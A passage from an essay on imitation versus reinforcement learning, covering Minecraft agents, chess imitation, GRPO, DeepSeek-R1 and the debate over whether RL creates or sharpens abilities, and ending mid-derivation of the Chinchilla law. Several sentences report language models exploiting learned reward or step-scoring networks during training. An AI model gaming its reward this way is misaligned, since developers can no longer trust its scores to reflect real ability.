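A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented DreamerV3, which learned from scratch and was the first program to collect diamonds without human data. Every copy its developers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The network learns from every moment of play, so DreamerV3 gains much more than VPT's method does from an hour in which the agent earns no reward.

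Comparing DreamerV3's 1,400 hours with VPT's 194,000 overstates DreamerV3's advantage, because it had easier controls. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command, while VPT had to drag ingredients around the screen with a mouse. DreamerV3 also received a list of what it was carrying, which VPT had to read from the picture.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, imposed the opposite restriction. Their program, Dreamer 4, had the 2,541 hours of contractor recordings but could not practise in the game. They had robots in mind, since practice in the real world is slow and a half-trained robot can be dangerous. Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

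The researchers first trained a world model to predict the next frames of the recordings from earlier frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to predict the player's next action (behavioural cloning) and when the player would achieve a goal such as obtaining iron. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model. It chose an action, the model generated what would follow and estimated the reward, and reinforcement learning made choices that led to higher rewards more likely. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the agent from moving too far from human behaviour.

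Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour attempts and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. The pickaxe rate was 11% for an agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model of images and text and was trained to imitate the same recordings.

| System | Recorded human play (hours) | Live practice (hours) | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 2,500 by contractors and 270,000 from the web | none | occasional wooden pickaxes |
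| VPT with reinforcement learning | the same | 194,000 | diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| DreamerV3 | none | 1,400 | diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | none | diamonds in 0.7% of attempts |

Part of Dreamer 4's advantage over VPT came from better imitation. A modern cloning agent trained only on the contractor recordings also did better than VPT, which was trained on a hundred times as much video, perhaps because the recordings contained the true actions, while VPT relied on inferred ones. Starting from the world model improved cloning further, and it worked better than starting from Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 had been trained on far more data of other kinds. Sutton objected that language models learn what a person would say and not what will happen, and in Minecraft, at least, learning to predict what will happen was better preparation for acting.

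The world model needed few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the videos but included the actions for only 100 hours of them. On two standard measures of image accuracy, those 100 hours gave 85% and 100% of the improvement in predicting an action's effects that the full set of actions gave. The model learned most of how the game behaves from the videos, and needed the actions mainly to connect this knowledge to the controls.

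The model remains a poor copy of the game. Its memory covers less than ten seconds, and objects in the player's inventory can change for no reason. A person attempting 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding in a boat, completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. An agent that has practised in a world where tools can vanish may learn habits that fail in the real game, though such errors would matter little to someone watching a clip.

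### How small errors add up

Practice inside the world model helped most with the items that take longest to reach. Theory predicts that pure imitation will have the most trouble with these items, because a longer task gives an imitator more chances to end up in situations it hasn't learned about.

Suppose a task has T steps, the imitator makes a mistake on a fraction ε of them, and it scores nothing for a step on which it is off course. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it loses εT steps on average. If it never recovers, a mistake on the first step loses all T of them, a mistake on the second loses T − 1, and so on. The average loss is then at most

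ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. In 2010, the machine learning researchers Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this order, εT², and showed that some very simple tasks reach it.

An imitator that makes one mistake per thousand steps loses a tenth of a step in a task of 100 steps and one step in a task of 1,000, if it recovers from its mistakes. If it never recovers, it loses about 5 steps in the short task and about 370 in the long one, so a task ten times as long makes the loss about 75 times as large. An imitator would need to make only one mistake in about 35,000 actions to have an even chance of completing Minecraft's 24,000 actions without any. People make mistakes far more often than that and still find diamonds, because they recover.

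The bound starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues reached their more hopeful result, that errors need not grow with length, by starting from a given number of recordings. They count the whole games in which the imitator would depart from the demonstrator at any point. With the logarithmic objective, the share of such games shrinks in proportion to the number of recordings. The imitator's average shortfall is at most

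RC/n

where R is the most that a game can be worth, n is the number of recorded games, and C depends on how many different behaviours the network could have learned. If C is 1,000 and there are 100,000 recordings, the shortfall is at most 1% of R. When only winning counts, R is the same for a long game as for a short one, so length makes no difference. When every step earns points, R grows with T, and so does the possible loss, but it no longer grows with T².

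Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and the video game BeamRider. After adjusting the scores for task length, they found that the imitator did not fall further behind the expert as the tasks got longer.

This version of the result assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator, that the same network makes the decisions at every step, as in a language model, and that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. When demonstrators vary, as human players and writers do, the shortfall can shrink much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so that halving it takes four times as many recordings. If every step also earns points, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T².

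Another way to limit the damage is to let the imitator act and have the expert show what to do in the situations it reaches. Foster and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this cannot improve on ordinary cloning in general. It may still help in practice, because a network often can't represent the expert exactly. AlphaGo Zero could easily get this kind of help, since its search could suggest a better move in any position the network reached. A language model gets nothing similar in pretraining, because it is trained to continue text that people wrote, without corrections to text it wrote itself.

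### Beating the people it copied

Both bounds limit how far an imitator can fall below its demonstrators, but they don't prevent it from doing better. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to play chess by predicting the next character in written records of games. The training data included neither a board nor the rules. The records came from the chess site Lichess and covered only games between players below a maximum rating.

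A model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1300, though neither was trained on games by anyone that strong. The models reached this level only when Zhang and colleagues lowered a setting called temperature. A model gives each move a probability and normally picks moves in proportion to these probabilities. At a low enough temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable move.

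Three imaginary players show why this helps. In each position there are two sensible-looking moves, one right and one wrong. Each player finds the right one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that has learned from all three and picks moves in proportion is also right 70% of the time. If it picks whatever most of the players would do, it is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

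0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

In a game with ten critical positions, a single player gets all of them right about 3% of the time, and the majority does so about 9% of the time. Adding more independent players makes the majority almost always right.

Errors that the players share do not cancel out. If everyone falls into a trap in one position out of five, a model that copies the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many similar players it learns from. In positions so hard that most players go wrong, copying the majority is worse than copying a player at random. If each of the three players finds the right move only 40% of the time, the majority finds it 35% of the time.

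In the chess experiment, choosing the most probable move raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but much of this gain came from a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the positions they could compare from these stronger players' games, and suggest that this left fewer individual mistakes to remove. Frequent slips may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but carelessness does not fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players also understand things that weaker ones do not, and a vote among weaker players cannot supply that understanding.

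An imitator can also gain by combining specialists. If one player knows openings and plays the rest at random, while another knows only endgames, the right move is still the most common one in both phases. Language models have this advantage, since no single person has read the literature of both medicine and contract law. But this combines knowledge that people already have. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

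AlphaGo Zero found new ways to play because a win in self-play could show that an unfamiliar move was good. An imitator that averages its sources would discard the same move as an error if only one player in a thousand had tried it.

### When human data is dispensable

Human data matters much more when a learner is unlikely to succeed by chance. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, and gives no reward until the end. A random learner succeeds about once in 10 billion attempts. An imitator that makes each choice correctly half the time succeeds about once in a thousand, which is frequent enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. Human data speeds up learning in such tasks, and it can be essential in practice when the series of choices is longer.

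Human data matters less when partial success earns a reward, so that small improvements lead to larger ones. This was true of Go but much less true of StarCraft, where half of a good plan was often worse than no plan, even though the game has exact rules and a clear winner.

How easily a system can practice is just as important. Dreamer 4 had no access to the game, so it could learn only from recordings, whereas DreamerV3 didn't need them because it could play for as long as necessary. Most intellectual work is closer to Dreamer 4's situation, since a company can't try a business plan a million times and a doctor can't test random treatments on patients. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because a computer can check many answers quickly, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models in both fields. Even there, human text is still valuable for getting past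 the cold start.

Some goals can't be stated without referring to people. Two programs that learned to communicate by practising together might develop an efficient code, but nothing in their practice would lead them to English. The meaning of an English word depends on how people use it, so a learner needs evidence of that use, which more computation can't replace. The same applies to laws, manners and taste.

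The value of human data also depends on the learner. In 2022, imitation looked like the practical way to get a program to find diamonds in Minecraft, but a year later DreamerV3 found them without any human play. Similarly, learning StarCraft without human data may be hard for the methods of 2019 but possible for a learner that explores better. The outer loop would have to find such a learner, and recordings of people playing StarCraft do not show how to build one.

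## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on text

After pretraining, developers now have language models practise mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer, much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. What today's strongest systems achieve is therefore evidence about imitation and search together, rather than imitation alone.

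### Learning from checked attempts

The model receives a question and writes several answers, each with its reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probability. A program then marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

A widely used version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

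Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of an answer with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, and penalises it for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

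Patel describes the method as a way of producing synthetic data, in which developers use computation to find good answers and then train the model to predict them much as it predicts internet text. In this sense the model still learns by imitation, with its own successful answers as the examples.

### Why imitation makes the search affordable

Suppose that a question has one right answer, ten particular tokens long, and that the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A network with random parameters has about one chance in 100,000 of guessing each token, so it gets the whole answer right about once in

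100,000¹⁰ = 10^50

attempts. Even at one FLOP per attempt, that is a billion times the evolution anchor. A pretrained model that gives each right token a probability of one half needs only about 1,000 attempts, the same as the imitator that had to make ten choices in a row. On this view, imitation doesn't have to supply the finished ability. It only has to make success common enough to reinforce.

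The example overstates the benefit of imitation, because natural selection kept partial successes. If the random network got credit for each right token, it would need about 100,000 attempts per token, or a million in all, and pretraining would reduce the number of attempts by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10^47. The amount of evolution's search that imitation replaces therefore depends on how much partial credit a task gives. Partial credit also made Go easier than StarCraft.

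A success rate of one in 1,000 is still low for GRPO. Fewer than 2% of groups of 16 answers would contain a success, so nearly all the computation would go to groups that teach the model nothing. Questions that the model always gets right also teach it nothing. With an equal number of attempts, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on questions of medium difficulty gave the best average results. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the starting model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

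### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually clean test of what reinforcement learning adds. DeepSeek took a model that had only been pretrained, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, and trained it with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO without first showing it any worked examples. The model was told only to reason and then give an answer. Fixed rules determined its rewards, based on whether the final number matched or the code passed its tests, for example, and on whether the response kept to the format. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the answers, because a model in training tends to find wrong answers that such a network scores highly.

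Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's share of right answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question repeatedly and gave its most common answer. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's.

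The answers also grew longer during training. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began to check its work, try other approaches and write "wait" before correcting itself, although the training did not reward these behaviors directly.

Reinforcement learning took little computation compared with pretraining. About 37 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token, so by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek capped the answers at 32,768 tokens for most of the reinforcement learning run. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, and generating them added another two FLOP per parameter per token, reinforcement learning took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.5% as much as pretraining. The average length is a guess, but doubling it would raise the figure to only about 1%.

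The starting model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek had earlier tried the same kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. According to DeepSeek, the large model later succeeded because pretraining on so much mathematics and code had enabled it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

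The web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and R1-Zero might have learned its habits of reasoning from those. To rule this out, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 one, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model. The improvement evidently didn't require examples of long machine reasoning. The result also shows that size is not the only factor, since this model was no bigger than the one that had failed, though it specialised in mathematics.

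R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train the public model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples that people had helped rewrite in a more natural style. This first lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, to 59.0%, but further training raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek blames the drop on the small number of examples. It also suspects that human solutions are poor material for teaching reasoning because they leave out the steps where people check and reconsider their work.

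### Does practice create abilities or sharpen them?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that the base model (the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning) could not solve, or it may have learned to produce reliably what the base model produced only occasionally. Researchers usually call the second possibility sharpening.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving both models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

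1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In a hypothetical case with two problems, the base model solves one 2% of the time and the other 0.5% of the time. With one attempt at each, its average success rate is about 1%. With 256 attempts at each, it solves the easier one 99% of the time and the harder one 72% of the time, for an average of 86%. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 90% on the easier problem and lowers it to zero on the harder one, the average for one attempt rises to 45%, but the average for 256 attempts falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the harder problem.

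That is roughly what Yue and colleagues found. They took base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and compared them with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, in one comparison by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The results were similar in programming and in mathematics with pictures, although developers had already tuned most of the starting models in those comparisons to follow instructions.

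In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. With each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

A model given 256 guesses will sometimes hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Code is also unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but they checked this on only two problems.

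A deeper problem with the measure is that a base model's success means little without a limit on k, the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually spell out a right solution. They reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. That is reasonable for a contest problem but may not be for longer work. Suppose a job takes 20 steps in a row and nobody can check them one by one. A model that gets each step right 20% of the time finishes once in 10^14 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about a third of the time. Making each step more reliable would then let the model finish a job that the base model would never complete in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a version of this view, arguing that reinforcement learning improves sub-tasks the model can already solve and so builds chains of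 reasoning that the base model lacked.

### Longer runs and newer experiments

Several later tests support the finding of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 problems from GSM8K that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token and got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though these were perhaps easy cases, since it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but acknowledged that 30 problems is a small set and that a different recipe might do better.

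ProRL is a reinforcement learning recipe that trains a model for many more steps than usual on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the copy that the model must stay close to. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles where its base model did poorly. The same paper reports a test on Manufactoria, a family of artificial programming problems designed to need unfamiliar strategies, with 742 problems for training and 100 for testing. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced no fully correct program in 128 attempts at each problem, but after reinforcement learning in stages, it solved every test problem.

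This is hard to describe as sharpening, at least at any practical number of attempts. But the model must have received some reward during training, either because it occasionally succeeded beyond the 128 attempts or because it got credit for doing part of the task. Longer training alone can also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

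Researchers have also studied the models' internals, with mixed results. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weights change along nearly straight lines during training, which suggests that the model keeps strengthening whatever it favoured early on. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds a change in the model's outputs but not in its internal representation of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. I would not rely heavily on any one of these results. For example, weights that change along a straight line can still produce a new ability, and a feature can be inactive at first because the model rarely wrote the kind of text that triggers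 it.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides have studied different starting points. Qu summarises work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two operations separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the two without having seen it done. Qu tested the same idea with three small models and five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each problem needed two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. The models were first trained differently, then all received the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on new problems, before and after GRPO.

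| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

Two of the models could do F and G perfectly but never combined them, and they did not improve with practice. Gemma initially did just as badly on the test problems. But according to its training logs, it solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough to raise its score to 48%. With 100 examples that combined F and G, all three models improved a lot.

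These experiments use toy tasks and tiny models, and Qu doesn't claim that the result carries over to real mathematics. If it does, a text collection could contain every ingredient of an idea and reinforcement learning would still never find the idea, unless the model sometimes combined the ingredients by chance. A sensible reading of the dispute is that practice can make an almost absent ability reliable but can't create one that is entirely absent. Many abilities fall into the first group, and the group grows as developers spend more on attempts.

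Copying a stronger model extends what a model can do more quickly than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts allowed per problem. A 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME, while a model from the same family that had copied R1 scored 72.6%. The strongest model has no better model to copy, so it depends on practice to learn anything that people haven't written down.

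### How little a long attempt teaches

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning on long tasks yields very little information per unit of computation. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens before receiving it, that is a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. If each token provides one bit that the model couldn't have predicted, pretraining yields 10,000 times as much information from the same number of tokens. For a task that takes a million tokens, it yields a million times as much.

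Even one bit is generous, because a verdict is worth a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. With a success rate of p, the average information in a verdict is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 0.011 bits when p is one in 1,000. So imitation helps here as well: by raising the success rate, it makes each attempt more informative.

Training on 5.3 million verdicts raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Those verdicts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of what the human genome can hold. A bit that indicates which line of reasoning works is evidently far more useful than a bit of pretraining text, much of which records details such as a minor character's surname. The small total is also some evidence for sharpening, since 670 kilobytes is enough to choose between abilities that a model already has but leaves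 little room for a large body of new knowledge.

Developers could also try to get more feedback from each attempt. DeepSeek tried two ways of doing this and dropped both. The first was to score each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored them. The second was a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than a Go position, and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

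Feedback on steps may matter less than it seems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites a proof by Jia and colleagues that, in some settings, learning from final verdicts is harder than learning from feedback on every step by at most a factor polynomial in the length. That rules out the exponential growth of the ten-token example. But a polynomial factor can still be impractically large. At a length of 10,000 tokens, a factor equal to the square of the length is 100 million.

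Ord's argument therefore applies most strongly to work that takes weeks and has no intermediate checks. Natural selection had the same problem, since a whole life provides little information beyond how many offspring survived. Enormous numbers of lives in parallel made up for this. A developer can also run many copies of a model at once, but only if the task itself can run on a computer.

Many tasks also have no reliable way to judge an answer. For writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek relied on human examples and on networks trained to predict which answer people would prefer. It used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of R1's final 1,700 training steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained on them for longer.

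### Whether such systems go beyond human knowledge

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, doubts that today's systems can originate ideas. He counts a learner as originating an idea if it comes up with the idea itself instead of copying it, even if others had the idea first. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and attach the word to it later, whereas language models get the concept from other people's use of the word. He also thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through a very rich search, and that researchers have few of them.

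His partner in the exchange, Abram Demski, put the chance of rapid, self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. Demski accepts that training on human text alone limits a model to roughly what people can write in quantity. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, since judging a proof is easier than finding one. Training on answers that a program can check raises it further. Such training might eventually approach what another participant called the deductive closure of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know.

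Demski adds that models can sometimes infer general rules. He cites an experiment in which a model that saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function during training could sometimes write the function's code. As evidence against his view, he reports that models explained textbook category theory to him well but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly different, though he hadn't yet tried this with reasoning models.

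A system limited to what follows logically from human knowledge (its deductive closure) could still prove any theorem provable from axioms people already have. The hard part is finding the proofs, which requires search.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They all came from an unreleased model, which also produced the result OpenAI claimed in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. A Lean check shows that a proof is valid for the statement as written, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and worth having.

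Even if many of the unchecked results turn out to be wrong, the rest would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a system trained on human text can only repeat it. They would not refute Benson-Tilsen, whose objection is about where concepts come from. A sceptic can say that the proofs come from applying existing ideas with great persistence, and that a specialist can follow them without learning a new way of thinking, whereas the greatest mathematics requires one. That may be true, but it is also true of most papers by human mathematicians. By that standard, few people have the disputed ability either, unless Benson-Tilsen is right that every child uses it to learn what a chair is.

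Mathematics, like Go, is also an unusually favourable case for reinforcement learning, because a proof checker can test an idea that nobody has had before. Testing a new idea in biology or economics requires an experiment.

A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before some discovery. If it had read nothing later than 1904 and arrived at special relativity, it could not have copied the idea. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B is a small version of this, since the model developed longer reasoning without having read the output of any reasoning model. The test is much harder to run for a scientific discovery. There is far less text from before 1905 than current models train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little to read. A success would be suspect if the training text included even one later preface or footnote. Removing one modern subject from an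 otherwise complete training set would avoid the shortage of text, but someone would have to find every passage that reveals the subject.

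## Why language models need so much more data than people

By adulthood a person has heard or read something like 200 million tokens. Patel gets this figure from 2,000 words an hour, which fits a simple check, since 18 years at 15 waking hours a day come to about 100,000 hours. Frontier language models, the strongest of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The gap is therefore about

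2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 tokens ÷ 2 × 10^8 tokens = 10^5 to 10^6

Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens alone would fill 75,000 lifetimes of talk and reading.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a report on a 2023 contest, put the data gap between language models and children at three or four orders of magnitude. The gap has grown since then because developers have kept adding text.

Part of the gap exists because the models learn more than any one person does. A model can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and medieval poetry in forty languages, and nobody leaves school able to do that. If Llama 3 had learned what a thousand different specialists know, its training would come to 75 lifetimes of language per specialist, which is still a lot but much closer to what one person gets. Nobody has measured how much of the gap breadth explains, and it can't explain why a machine needs more data than a person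 to learn a single skill.

Driving is Patel's main example of such a skill. A teenager learns it in about 20 hours. Patel thinks self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of looking and moving as practice. The comparison puts self-driving systems at a disadvantage, because their networks have to fit on the car's computer, and small networks need more examples than large ones to do equally well. One recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while the largest language models take up terabytes. Byrnes still considers the example fair. He points out that nobody can take an existing algorithm, train it on 18 years' worth of videos, games and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours.

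### If evolution was our pretraining

The most common defence of language models' need for more data is that evolution already pretrained people. Patel's first answer is that the genome is too small to hold trained weights, though it could hold compressed ones. His better answer is that if the trillions of tokens used in pretraining only made up for evolution, a pretrained model should then learn as quickly as an educated adult.

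Even after pretraining, language models need much more data than people to learn a new skill through further training. A programmer can learn another programming language from a manual and some practice, whereas developers who want a model to gain a professional skill collect examples from hundreds of experts. In reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds or thousands of answers to a practice problem that a student would try once or twice.

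But pretrained models can learn quickly from a prompt. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists several narrow comparisons in which neural networks seem to learn about as well as people or animals from little data. In one test, models had to translate an unfamiliar language with the help of a single grammar book. What models learn this way lasts only as long as the prompt, whereas people can remember for years what they learn in an afternoon.

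Patel's argument therefore counts against the idea that evolution's head start explains the whole gap, but it doesn't show that the head start is unimportant. Evolution may have supplied both a rich starting point and a way to turn a single experience into lasting skill. Pretraining on text seems to provide much of the starting point. It also gives models some ability to learn quickly, but what they learn this way mostly doesn't last.

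### What children see and hear

Counting words leaves out what a child sees, hears and touches. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Meta, estimated that a four-year-old had taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, more than 50 times as much as a language model's training text. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas by Koch and colleagues in 2006 suggest only about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's rate.

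Even the lower rate gives a large total. Take a million fibres in one eye, add 20% for what the other eye contributes, and assume 2 × 10^8 waking seconds by age 12:

10^6 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × 2 × 10^8 s = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

A frontier text corpus of 4 × 10^13 tokens holds about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at roughly four characters per token and one bit per character. Measured in bits, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through their eyes, so the child no longer looks like an efficient learner.

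Gwern considers such totals meaningless because most of what people see is predictable. Someone looking at a computer screen receives millions of bits a second, but very little of that is new information. He notes that models can represent an image in a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At 300 tokens for each waking second, the same 12 years come to 6 × 10^10 tokens. This is within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses up to adulthood. The text corpus is then more than 600 times larger than the child's experience, instead of 15 times smaller. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much of each second's input is counted as new.

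People who are blind from birth provide better evidence than either count, because they grow up without sight but with the same general intelligence as anyone else. Byrnes guesses that vision accounts for more than 99% of the sensory data that reach the brain. If so, a blind child receives less than about 2.4 × 10^13 bits by age 12, around a seventh of the information in the text corpus. Patel makes the same point about deaf people, who he says take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. His claim seems less certain, since a deaf child in a signing family can take in language all day.

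The senses may well matter, since blind children can still hear, touch and move around. Perhaps any one rich sense is enough to teach a child about objects, causes and other people. But the quantity of sensory data can't explain why people learn quickly. If it did, blindness would do much more harm, because it removes nearly all of that data.

Children can also choose what to attend to, which in theory could close the whole gap. To find a boundary hidden among a million positions, a learner that picks its own questions needs only about 20, because each answer halves the range, while one that receives random examples may need around a million. Gwern doubts that children explore this well. Many watch the same video hundreds of times, and as a child he spent weeks running Mario into a game's first pit to hear the sound effect. This is good evidence that children aren't ideal explorers, but it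 is weaker evidence about language learning, because a child who asks what something is called usually gets an answer.

### Larger brains and the Chinchilla law

A human brain has about 10^14 synapses. Patel puts the largest current models at roughly 5 × 10^12 parameters, so if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large. Larger models learn more from each token, and some people expect models to learn as efficiently as people once the models are as large as brains.

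A formula from 2022 makes it possible to check this. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained to test their findings. They had first trained several hundred smaller language models of different sizes and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −log(probability the model assigns to the correct token) over the tokens it has to predict, so lower is better. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

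Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget, a developer who doubles N has to halve D. At the best split, moving a little computation from data to parameters gains exactly as much as it loses. This happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so the parameter term is β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit, so that the parameter term vanishes. The smaller amount of data D′ that gives the same loss satisfies

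B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

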